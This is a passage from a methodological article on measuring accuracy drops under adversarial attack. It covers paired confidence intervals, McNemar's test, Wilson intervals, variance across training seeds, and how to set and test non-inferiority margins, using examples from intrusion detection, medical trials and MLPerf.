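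Attacks also add randomness. PGD often starts from a random point near the input, and automated jailbreak searches choose wordings partly at random. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), results from three runs of one such search agreed only moderately on which requests got through (average correlation 0.62), while repeated gradings of the same responses agreed closely (0.93). *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends repeating complete runs and recording the outcome for each request. Several responses within one run don't count as repeats, because they all depend on the same search.

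### An interval from one test set

Suppose an attack lowers a model's accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 96.0 to 94.0 percent. The model gets 30 inputs wrong that it got right without the attack, and gets 10 right that it had gotten wrong.

To find the uncertainty, give each input a score of 1 if it flipped from right to wrong, −1 if it flipped from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. With $L$ and $G$ again the shares of inputs lost and gained, the mean score is the drop, $L - G$, and the mean of the squared scores is $L + G$. The variance is therefore $L + G - (L - G)^2$, and dividing it by the number of inputs $n$ gives the squared standard error:

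$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{L + G - (L - G)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.03 + 0.01 - 0.02^2}{1000}} = 0.0063$$

The standard error is 0.63 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the drop, from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the researchers repeated the test on many fresh samples of 1,000 inputs, about 95 percent of the intervals computed this way would contain the model's true drop.

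Someone who has only the two accuracies, $a$ and $a'$, can't pair the answers and has to treat the scores as if they came from separate samples:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{a'(1-a')}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04 + 0.94 \times 0.06}{1000}} = 0.0097$$

Without pairing, the interval widens to 0.1 to 3.9 points. Pairing is more precise because an input that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other, so its difficulty cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Here, an unpaired test would need 2.4 times as many inputs to be as precise.

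When testers attack only the inputs the model got right, and by convention count the rest as still wrong, no answer can change from wrong to right. A two-point drop then consists entirely of 20 answers that changed from right to wrong, and the interval is narrower still.

| Treatment of the same two-point drop | Standard error (points) | 95 percent interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 0.97 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
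| Paired, 30 lost and 10 gained | 0.63 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Paired, wrong answers stay wrong: 20 lost | 0.44 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The interval is narrowest because the convention changes what the drop measures, not because the test is better. The drop becomes the share of inputs that the attack broke instead of the net loss, so authors need to say which convention they used. If the attack in the example had broken 30 inputs and the tester had ignored the 10 gains, the drop would have been three points.

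All three intervals assume the inputs are independent. Network records often aren't, because one intrusion can produce dozens of nearly identical connections. If the 1,000 inputs came from 50 sessions of 20 connections each, and all the connections in a session flipped together, the test would contain only 50 independent cases. The paired interval would be about 4.5 times as wide and run from −3.5 to 7.5 points. Tests of long operation have the same problem when readings are taken close together in time.

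### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If the attack made no difference overall, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test ignores the other 960 inputs because the model was right both times or wrong both times on them. Williams gives the usual statistic, here applied to the example:

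$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|30 - 10| - 1)^2}{30 + 10} = 9.0$$

The corresponding p-value is about 0.003, meaning that an attack with no net effect would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in a thousand. When there are only a handful of flips, the statistic is inaccurate, and it's better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

The test is of limited use for a claim of robustness, because few people doubt that an attack can do some harm and the useful figure is how much. If answers that were already wrong are always counted as wrong under attack, flips can go only from right to wrong, and the coin-toss comparison makes no sense. A more serious mistake is to read a large p-value as evidence that the attack had no effect. With 100 inputs, 3 lost and 1 gained, accuracy again falls by two points, but the p-value is about 0.6 and the paired interval for the drop runs from roughly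 −2 to 6 points. A test with so few inputs can easily miss a loss of five points.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) reports an even smaller test, which gave two language models the same 20 written clinical cases in Standard English and in Nigerian Pidgin. Changing the language is not an attack, but the uncertainty in the drop is calculated the same way. Llama 3.1 diagnosed 16 cases correctly in English and 13 in Pidgin. NatLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages, diagnosed 17 correctly in English and 11 in Pidgin. The paper describes both models as showing "significant accuracy degradation".

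They also report how often each model's diagnosis changed. Llama changed three diagnoses and lost three correct ones, so all three went from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way one time in four, which gives a p-value of 0.25. NatLAS changed 10 diagnoses and had a net loss of 6 correct ones. Only two combinations fit these totals, either 7 lost and 1 gained (p = 0.07) or 8 lost and 2 gained (p = 0.11). Neither model's decline is therefore statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. NatLAS's 30-point drop may well be real, and would be serious if so, but 20 cases are too few to rule out chance.

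### When errors are very few

In a much stronger experiment from the same audit, Gabriel and Yusuf attacked a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They used a single-step gradient attack on 150 test images, and accuracy fell from 89.3 to 62.0 percent at the smallest change they tried. The results table gives a 95 percent interval of 54.2 to 69.8 for the attacked score and 89.3 to 89.3 for the clean score.

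An interval with no width is wrong for the clean accuracy, which was measured on the same 150 images as the attacked score and would have been different on another 150. The network got 134 of the images right, so a suitable interval is about 83.4% to 93.3%. People often treat clean accuracy as fixed and put error bars only on the results under attack. That does little harm here, because even if the two scores are treated as separate samples, the drop of 27.3 points has an interval of about 18 to 37, and the network is clearly fragile. It matters much more for a drop of two points, which would be only three of the 150 images.

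The usual formula for a proportion can also produce a zero-width interval by itself. The formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share. When $\hat p$ is 0 or 1, the square root is zero. The X-ray network got all 50 clean COVID-19 images right, so this formula would put its true accuracy on such images at exactly 100 percent.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every true rate at which the observed count would not be surprising, and calculates the expected scatter from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

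$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 50 right answers out of 50, the Wilson interval is 92.9 to 100 percent. Gabriel and Yusuf write that they used the Wilson method, but their printed intervals match the usual formula. The two methods differ by less than half a point for a score of 62.0 percent.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the probability of each possible count. At least 95 percent of such intervals are guaranteed to contain the true value, but they are usually wider than necessary.

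Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated test results, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 100 percent. They miss more often when the true accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 98 percent gets all 100 questions right about 13 percent of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results thousands of times, did badly on small tests. For clustered questions, only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at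 every size they tried.

They accept that the usual formula works when a test has thousands of independent questions, but they argue for abandoning it anyway because the alternatives are just as easy to run and do no worse on large tests. This argument is persuasive for attack tests, because a large test set can still contain very few errors or very few hostile inputs.

After adversarial training, the power-grid detector missed 3 of 90 anomalies under attack. The usual formula gives an interval of −0.4 to 7.0 percent for the miss rate, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval is 1.1 to 9.3 percent. Before the attack and the retraining, the detector missed 1 of 90, with a Wilson interval of 0.2 to 6.0 percent. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no real change in the miss rate to far more than a tripling.

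If answers that were wrong before the attack are always counted as wrong after it, the drop is the proportion of inputs lost, so the Wilson formula applies directly. For 20 losses in 1,000 inputs, it gives an interval of 1.3 to 3.1 points instead of 1.1 to 2.9. For 3 losses in 150, it gives 0.7 to 5.7, so a measured drop of two points is consistent with a true drop of five. If wrong answers that become right under attack are also counted and the test set is small, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian interval.

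### Training the model again

The intervals so far describe a model that is already trained. To learn about the training method, researchers have to train more models. Suppose they repeat the whole procedure with five seeds and measure drops of 1.2, 2.0, 2.9, 1.6 and 4.3 points. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.23, so the standard error of the mean is $1.23/\sqrt{5} = 0.55$. Five results give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The 95 percent interval is 0.9 to 3.9 points.

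This interval is for the average drop over many training runs, and the next model's drop could easily fall outside it. If the drops are roughly normally distributed, a 95 percent prediction range for one more model is −1.4 to 6.2 points. Researchers who published only their best seed would report a drop of 1.2 points, half the average.

Pooling the answers as though the researchers had tested 5,000 inputs would also be wrong. It would shrink the interval to about 0.6 points either side of the mean by ignoring how much the five models differ. If all five models are tested on the same 1,000 inputs, the seed interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of inputs. Resampling both seeds and inputs addresses this, though five seeds are few to resample from.

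A small number of extra seeds makes a big difference. With the same standard deviation of 1.23 points, the interval would extend this far on either side of the mean:

| Number of seeds | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.9 |

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) is suitably cautious about results from three seeds. Two versions of its image recogniser differed by only 0.03 points on average, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to 1.7. The paper calls the means close but explicitly does not claim that the versions perform equally well.

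### How much seeds matter for robustness

Clean accuracy often varies little from seed to seed. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained image classifiers with 50 seeds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were about 0.5 points apart. These figures understate the effect of the seed, because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer.

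Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a far larger spread in certified robustness. They trained ten small networks of the same design on handwritten digits, each with a different seed, and stopped each at about 99.4 percent accuracy. For each network, they used a verification program to check whether it could prove, on 100 test images, that no change within ε would alter the answer. At ε = 0.007, the proof succeeded for 54.3 percent of the images on average. The standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points, compared with 0.057 points for clean accuracy, and the largest gap between two seeds was 83 points.

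The average certified share fell from 81.6 percent at ε = 0.006 to 22.3 percent at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. Where the curve is this steep, a seed that shifts it slightly to the left or right will greatly change the result at a fixed ε. A plot across many values of ε would show how small such a shift is.

These networks were also trained normally, which doesn't make proofs easier, and the verifier had only five minutes per image. Hummel and colleagues' undefended digit network lost only about one point under PGD at ε = 0.02, almost three times the perturbation budget used here. So the verifier probably failed to certify many images that were safe. The experiment shows that a certificate can depend heavily on the seed, but not that accuracy under attack varies as much.

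Le and Cao repeated the test on images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they contained frost. The standard deviation was 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six budgets and 11.8 at the sixth. With only 100 images, chance differences in which images a network handles well could alone produce a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points. To see whether some seeds were really better, Le and Cao split the images into halves and compared the results. For digits, the seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). For frost, the correlations were only 0.31 to 0.83, so part of a seed's apparent advantage came from the particular images in the test.

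Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing because the standard deviation across seeds exceeds them. The papers should have reported intervals, but this comparison is too harsh. Le and Cao use the standard deviation from the budget where it was largest, and they apply results from small, ordinarily trained networks to methods designed for certification, which may vary much less.

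The accuracy of adversarially trained models under attack can be fairly consistent across seeds. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results from three seeds for each of four training methods, under a version of AutoAttack that changes only a few pixels. Mean accuracy under attack ranged from 61.2 to 65.5 percent across the methods, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. But with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two runs of the same method would still differ by more than two points about one time in twenty, which could make an ineffective change look like an improvement.

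### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

If the model and the attack are both deterministic, the drop on a given set of 1,000 inputs has no uncertainty. In the worked example, it is exactly two points. The interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points applies only when someone uses those inputs to estimate the drop on similar ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all possible questions similar to those in the test. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean.

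Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual questions. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so even benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, is uncertain. According to NIST's summary, the standard interval around a simple average was too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions. The interval was valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and asking each question several times made it narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

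The intervals for generalized accuracy were narrowest with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is given by

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \text{ability}_i + \text{difficulty}_j,$$

where the second term is lower for harder questions and varies at random from question to question. A tester could add a term for the attack, and others for the seed or for groups of related inputs, and estimate them all together. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, which the tester has to check.

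The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two sets of reasoning tasks in the NIST study both averaged about 83 percent. The models were fairly consistent on each word problem about tables but did much better on some than on others. They were less consistent on each problem about logical validity. Equal average drops under attack could differ in the same way.

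None of these tests involved an attacker. Generalized accuracy applies to future inputs only if they resemble a random draw from the same population, but an attacker can look for the inputs on which the model is weakest. A narrow interval for the average drop doesn't show how far accuracy would fall on those inputs.

### When retraining is too expensive

Researchers often object that repeating adversarial training takes too much compute. An update that first runs a ten-step PGD attack needs roughly eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Training with five seeds therefore takes about as much compute as 55 ordinary runs, not counting any repeated tuning.

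*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) makes a typical compromise. It reports five seeds for models of handwritten digits, where the results varied little, and treats one seed per model as representative for the larger networks trained on colour images. This is better than not checking, but seed variation on a data set that needs little compute does not reliably predict the variation on one that needs more. Le and Cao's maximum standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 points on one data set and 11.8 on the other.

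The objection doesn't apply to every source in the table. If researchers save each answer, they can compute a paired interval without running the model again. Rerunning the attack requires no training and usually takes much less computing than training does. Running Khalil and colleagues' attack tests ten times would have added only about 16 percent to their project's computing time.

When researchers can afford some retraining, they get more from it by varying several things at once. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between results that share the same fixed choices, such as the settings from one round of tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues show that the variance of an average over $k$ runs is

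$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as runs are added, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the average of any number of runs is no more precise than the average of two fully independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found about this limit in the most favourable of their tasks when they varied only the starting weights. When they also varied the data split, the order of the data and the other random choices in training, the same number of runs gave an average as precise as that of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning for every run.

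Without these repeats, the claim has to be narrower. In the worked example, a single training run supports the claim that this model lost 2.0 points under this attack, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.2 for similar inputs. One run isn't enough to attribute that drop to the training method in general. Five seeds on one data split would support a claim about the average drop for models trained this way on this data, with the settings already chosen. A claim that the method would do as well on a new sample of data needs new splits, and new tuning if other users will have to tune it themselves.

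An operator who plans to use the exact model that was tested doesn't need to know how models trained from other seeds would have performed. Le and Cao object that picking the best of several seeds is a form of tuning on the test data, and they're right if the same data is used to choose the seed and to compute the published score. The operator can avoid this by choosing the seed on one set of inputs and measuring the drop on another. The claim would then cover only that model, and retraining it with new data would require another attack test.

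## How large a drop may be before the claim fails

No single percentage separates robust models from fragile ones, so a drop of one to five points isn't evidence for or against robustness until someone has decided how much loss is acceptable. Mislabeling two more pictures in a hundred is a small nuisance in a photo album, but missing two more intrusions in a hundred may cost a detector's owner a lot of money. Researchers have to set the acceptable loss, called the margin, before the test, based on the consequences of errors. They then have to show that the true drop is smaller than the margin, allowing for measurement uncertainty.

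Some uses also need a minimum accuracy. A model that falls from 60 to 59 percent stays within a three-point margin but may still be too inaccurate to use.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Authors who set no margin sometimes report that accuracy under attack did not differ significantly from clean accuracy. This may only mean that the test had too few inputs, as in the McNemar example, which had 100. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2020) calls it a logical flaw to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect, even when the sample is large.

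The practice also rewards weak tests, because a researcher who wants to write "no significant drop" need only test fewer inputs.

Very large tests, by contrast, can detect drops too small for most users to care about. For example, if 1 percent of 100,000 answers flip and accuracy falls by 0.1 points, the p-value is about 0.002, so the drop is almost certainly real.

### Testing against a margin

The null hypothesis in McNemar's test is that the attack has no net effect. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is instead that the drop is too large, and the data must refute it.

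1. Fix the margin Δ before seeing any results.
2. Assume that the true drop is at least Δ.
3. Attack the model, then compute the drop $d$ and its standard error SE from the paired answers.
4. Compute the one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

$$U = d + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

If $U$ is below Δ, reject the assumption and claim that the drop is within the margin. Otherwise, the claim fails.

The multiplier 1.645 limits the risk of a false claim. If the true drop is exactly Δ, the bound falls below Δ in about 5 percent of repetitions, and less often if the true drop is larger.

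In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the drop was 2.0 points and the standard error was 0.63, so the upper bound is 3.04 points. The claim passes with a five-point margin and narrowly fails with a three-point one. With only 100 inputs and the same flip rates, the claim would fail with either margin, because the smaller sample would increase the standard error and raise the bound to 5.3 points.

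Failing the three-point margin doesn't prove that the true drop exceeds three points. The matching lower bound is 0.96 points, so the data are consistent with drops on both sides of the margin, and testing more inputs might settle the question. If the margin had been 0.5 points, the data would have shown that the drop exceeds it, because the whole range lies above 0.5.

Sometimes the claim is that accuracy is unchanged, not merely no worse. An operator might need this after tuning a second system to the old error rate. Such a claim can be tested with two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that accuracy fell by at least Δ in the first test and that it rose by at least Δ in the second, and the researchers must reject both. This is equivalent to checking whether the two-sided 90 percent interval lies between −Δ and Δ. In the example, that interval runs from 0.96 to 3.04, which is inside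 ±5 but not ±3. A 90 percent interval is enough because it leaves out 5 percent at each end, and the true drop can't be beyond both limits at once.

Even two one-sided tests on accuracy don't show whether individual answers stayed the same, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. A claim that the model will keep giving the same answers needs a separate margin for the share of answers that change under attack.

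### How many inputs the test needs

Researchers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. Let δ be the true drop and $f$ the share of inputs that flip in either direction. For an 80 percent chance of passing, δ has to lie 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors below the margin, where the second number comes from the 80 percent. Putting in the paired standard error and solving for the number of inputs gives

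$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, (f - \delta^2)}{(\Delta - \delta)^2}.$$

| True drop (points) | Inputs that flip (%) | Margin (points) | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 5 | about 270 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 3 | about 2,450 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 3 | about 6,160 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 3 | about 9,740 |

The number of inputs required depends most on the distance between the true drop and the margin, because the formula squares that distance. Reducing the distance from three points to one multiplies the required inputs by nine. When the true drop equals the margin, adding inputs does not help. The example with 1,000 inputs had only about a 48 percent chance of passing a three-point margin, so its narrow failure is unsurprising.

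Researchers can estimate δ and $f$ in a pilot run on separate inputs. The formula assumes independent inputs, so if all the connections in a session flip together, $n$ is the number of sessions.

Supporting a margin for one type of error requires enough inputs of that type. The power-grid detector's test set had 495 records but only 90 anomalies. Even if the detector had lost none of the 90 under attack, the exact upper bound on the share lost would have been $1 - 0.05^{1/90}$, or 3.3 percent, which is too high to support a three-point margin for the detection rate.

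### A margin derived from costs

Imagine a detector that screens 100,000 connections a day, of which 100 are hostile. A missed attack costs the owner $2,000 on average, and a false alarm takes up $10 of an analyst's time. The owner could instead use an older rule-based filter that intruders' disguises don't affect. On ordinary traffic, the filter's errors cost $10,000 a day more than the detector's. The detector therefore remains the better choice as long as an attack adds less than $10,000 a day to its costs:

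$$100 \times 2{,}000 \times m + 99{,}900 \times 10 \times r < 10{,}000,$$

where $m$ is the fall in the detection rate and $r$ the rise in the false-alarm rate, both as fractions.

If intruders disguise only their own traffic, $r$ is zero and the detection rate can fall by up to 5 points before the claim fails. That adds five missed attacks a day and lowers accuracy by 0.005 points. If the attack only causes false alarms, the false-alarm rate can rise by about 1 point, which lowers accuracy by about the same amount. The acceptable drop in accuracy is 200 times as large in the second case because a missed attack does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm.

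A single accuracy margin cannot cover both detection and false alarms. Under a one-point margin, a detector that missed all 100 attacks would pass, because those misses would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The owner should set a separate margin for each rate, such as 3 points for detection and 0.4 points for false alarms. An attack that reached both limits would cost $9,996 a day.

The owner needs about 2,450 hostile connections to test the three-point margin on detection if the true fall is 2 points and 4 percent of answers flip. Ordinary traffic would take over three weeks to supply that many, so a tester would normally collect or generate more.

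The limit depends heavily on the cost estimates. If a missed attack costs $10,000, the detection rate may fall by only 1 point before the filter becomes the better choice. If a missed attack costs the original $2,000 but intruders are active on only one day in five, the filter's extra cost comes to $50,000 per day of attack, and the limit rises to 25 points. Break-even is also the most lenient margin the owner could defend, and an owner who fears a single ruinous intrusion would choose a stricter one. These choices are all open to argument, but the owner can debate them before the test, when nobody knows which answer would favour the model.

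### Margins in computing and medicine

MLPerf Inference is a set of benchmarks for comparing how fast computer systems run trained models. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits makes the model faster but can make it less accurate, so the organisers limit the loss. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, most targets in version 4.0 required 99 percent of the score the model reaches with 32-bit numbers, and several benchmarks also had a 99.9 percent version. ResNet-50, which classified 76.46 percent of photographs correctly, could lose 0.76 points. BERT-large, which answers questions about a text, had an F1 score of 90.874 and could lose 0.91 points under the looser target or 0.09 under the stricter one.

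A stricter margin can make a system slower. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives the company's own results for versions 5.0 and 5.1. On a model that recommends products, offline throughput per processor was 87,228 under the 99 percent accuracy target and 48,666 under the 99.9 percent target. The looser target allowed ten times the accuracy loss, and throughput was 79 percent higher.

For version 6.0, MLCommons (2026) added GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, and set fixed minimum scores for it, such as 74.95 percent on graduate-level science questions. The organisers ran the tests several times to find reliable thresholds, and entrants' systems must attempt each science question five times. An additional check measures accuracy in the mode used for the speed test, because an entrant could otherwise qualify with an accurate set-up and then use a less accurate one for speed. Robustness papers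 need the same precaution, since a buyer may not install a defence in the slow set-up that makes it accurate.

These limits are the same for every entrant, and entrants know them beforehand. But they are meant to make comparisons between computers fair, and the tests involve no attacker, so an author can't use the 1 percent limit to justify an accuracy loss in an intrusion detector.

The margin in a large medical trial was more closely tied to the consequences. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, radiologists read the mammograms with support from AI, which also selected the mammograms that needed two readers. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that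 screening didn't detect and a doctor diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial's registration, as reproduced by Veeva, allowed the rate to be at most 20 percent higher with AI than without it, and mentions radiologists' workload as a consideration alongside the number of cancers.

The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI-supported method passed because the upper limit was below 1.20. The difference between the groups was not significant (reported p = 0.41), but that alone would not have been enough to pass. In a trial a quarter of the size with the same two rates, the difference would also not have been significant (p of about 0.67), but the method would have failed because the interval would have reached roughly 1.6.

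A 20 percent margin can be small in absolute terms. For a rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, it allows a rise of 0.035 percentage points, or about 35 more cancers per 100,000 women. Khalil and colleagues' detector mislabelled 1.27 percent of clean connections, so the same margin would let its accuracy fall by 0.25 points. Even the mildest attack in their table lowered it by 0.84 points.

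Drug regulators have dealt with this question for decades. When a new drug is meant to be about as good as an existing one, the European Medicines Agency requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and it warns in its guideline that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The guideline uses the upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval, which is stricter than the one-sided bound above. In the detector example, this would raise the limit from 3.04 to 3.23 points without changing the verdicts. The agency's draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comments until 31 May 2026.

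Laboratories follow a similar practice when they modify a testing process. Under iTeh Standards' *Standard Practice for Evaluating Equivalence of Two Testing Processes*, subject experts usually agree before the test on a limit that represents a worst-case difference.

A margin set in advance can still be too large. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials, SPORTIF III and V, that compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with warfarin. The margin was 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other blockages caused by clots. Ximelagatran passed in both trials, but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because the drug might damage the liver.

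| Test | Limit | Largest acceptable loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography trial | 20 percent more interval cancers | 0.035 |
| MLPerf, BERT-large, stricter target | 99.9 percent of the reference score | 0.09 |
| MLPerf, ResNet-50 | 99 percent of the reference score | 0.76 |
| SPORTIF III and V | 2 points more strokes and clots | 2, which FDA advisers found too generous |

A two-point loss was too much in one field, and the limit in another is below 0.05 points. The outcomes are too different to rank these margins by strictness, but none supports a general rule that losses below 5 points are small.

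### QSTAformer's 5 percent

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) do state a limit in *QSTAformer*. They write that after adversarial training, accuracy meets "industrial-grade application standards (≥95%)" with a loss of at most 5 percent. Their model predicts whether the voltage in a power grid will recover in the seconds after a fault. It combines a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a simulated quantum circuit. They attacked it with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum.

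The article names no standard for either figure. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standards it cites cover the communication delay and measurement error of grid sensors, not the accuracy of a classifier. The article also does not derive the figures from the consequences of a wrong prediction.

| Version of the system | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under attack (%) | Drop (points) |
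|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 63.89 | 54.17 | 9.72 |
| With refined labels | 79.78 | 73.17 | 6.61 |
| With extra synthetic data | 88.50 | 82.25 | 6.25 |
| With both | 99.91 | 95.43 | 4.48 |

Li and colleagues tested each version under attack, so readers can see how much the labels and the synthetic data contribute to the result. They kept the attacks physically plausible by limiting the changes to the typical error of the grid's sensors, and they repeated the experiment with several seeds.

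The result meets even their own limits only narrowly. Accuracy of 95.43 percent is 0.43 points above the required level, and Li and colleagues report that results varied between seeds by less than 1 percent. A variation of half a point could therefore put another training run below 95. The figure is also an average over three attacks, so unless all three did equal damage, at least one pushed accuracy below 95.43. Yet the article's conclusion says accuracy stayed above that value.

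The error rate rose from 0.09 to 4.57 percent, about fiftyfold. In the proposed system, a prediction of instability immediately triggers emergency measures, so a false alarm would disrupt a healthy grid. A missed instability would leave a failing grid without those measures. A grid operator would want a separate margin for each kind of error, and a 95 percent accuracy level doesn't determine either one.

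As adopted in 2024, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum drop. A developer who relies on it still has to justify a margin for the particular use.

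### Choosing the margin after the data

Suppose researchers measure an upper bound of 3.04 points and only then announce a margin of 3.1. The claim passes, but it would have passed with any data, because they could always have picked a margin just above the bound. Campbell and Gustafson call this the pathological case. The usual 5 percent limit on false claims no longer applies, because a procedure that always claims success will also claim it when the claim is false.

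In practice, a margin may depend only partly on the data. Campbell and Gustafson simulated tests in which the margin was sometimes chosen to fit the data and sometimes independent of them. The rate of false claims rose as the margin depended more on the data, and stayed at the intended 5 percent when the margin was independent. They conclude that a test is valid only if the margin is independent of the data, and that setting the margin in advance is one way to guarantee this.

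A margin can also be independent if it comes from outside the study. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, tried and failed to show that it was better than another treatment. They had set no non-inferiority margin, but the FDA had a standard one for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar. The upper limit of the trial's confidence interval was 0.3, so the FDA's reviewer accepted that the drug was not inferior. Machine-learning researchers seldom have a standard margin. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that somebody other than the researchers set the margin, because researchers have an incentive to publish a success.

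Tightening a margin afterwards is less clear-cut than loosening it. European drug regulators advised in 2001 that researchers may claim a narrower margin if a trial comfortably passes the original one, but may not widen the margin if the trial fails. By that rule, researchers who had fixed a five-point margin could report that the drop was below 3.1 points, but those who had fixed a three-point margin could not switch to 3.1. Campbell and Gustafson point out that it would then be prudent always to start with the widest margin possible. They also cite a statistician's warning that a claim of the tightest margin the data allow would be confirmed only about half the time in an identical second test, because the new upper bound is as likely to be above the old one as below it.

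Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, reject this dispute's underlying assumption that researchers should give a pass-or-fail verdict. They would report the upper bound and leave the decision to the people who bear the consequences. In the example, researchers would report that the drop is below 3.04 points, using a method that gives a correct bound in at least 95 percent of repetitions. Anyone whose losses grow with the drop can convert that bound into a limit on their own losses. If the 3.04 points referred to the invented detector's detection rate, its owner could conclude with the same confidence that the extra missed attacks would cost less than about $6,100 a day.

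Koobs and Koning argue that a fixed margin is appropriate only when the consequences depend solely on which side of a single threshold the drop falls, as in MLPerf, where a system either qualifies or doesn't. Most uses have no such threshold, and they argue in a plain-language summary that neither an expert nor a convention can create a natural margin where none exists. Campbell and Gustafson had allowed researchers without a margin to report the confidence interval, but considered this less formal than a test. Koobs and Koning reply that the guarantee on the bound is just as formal and more useful for decisions.

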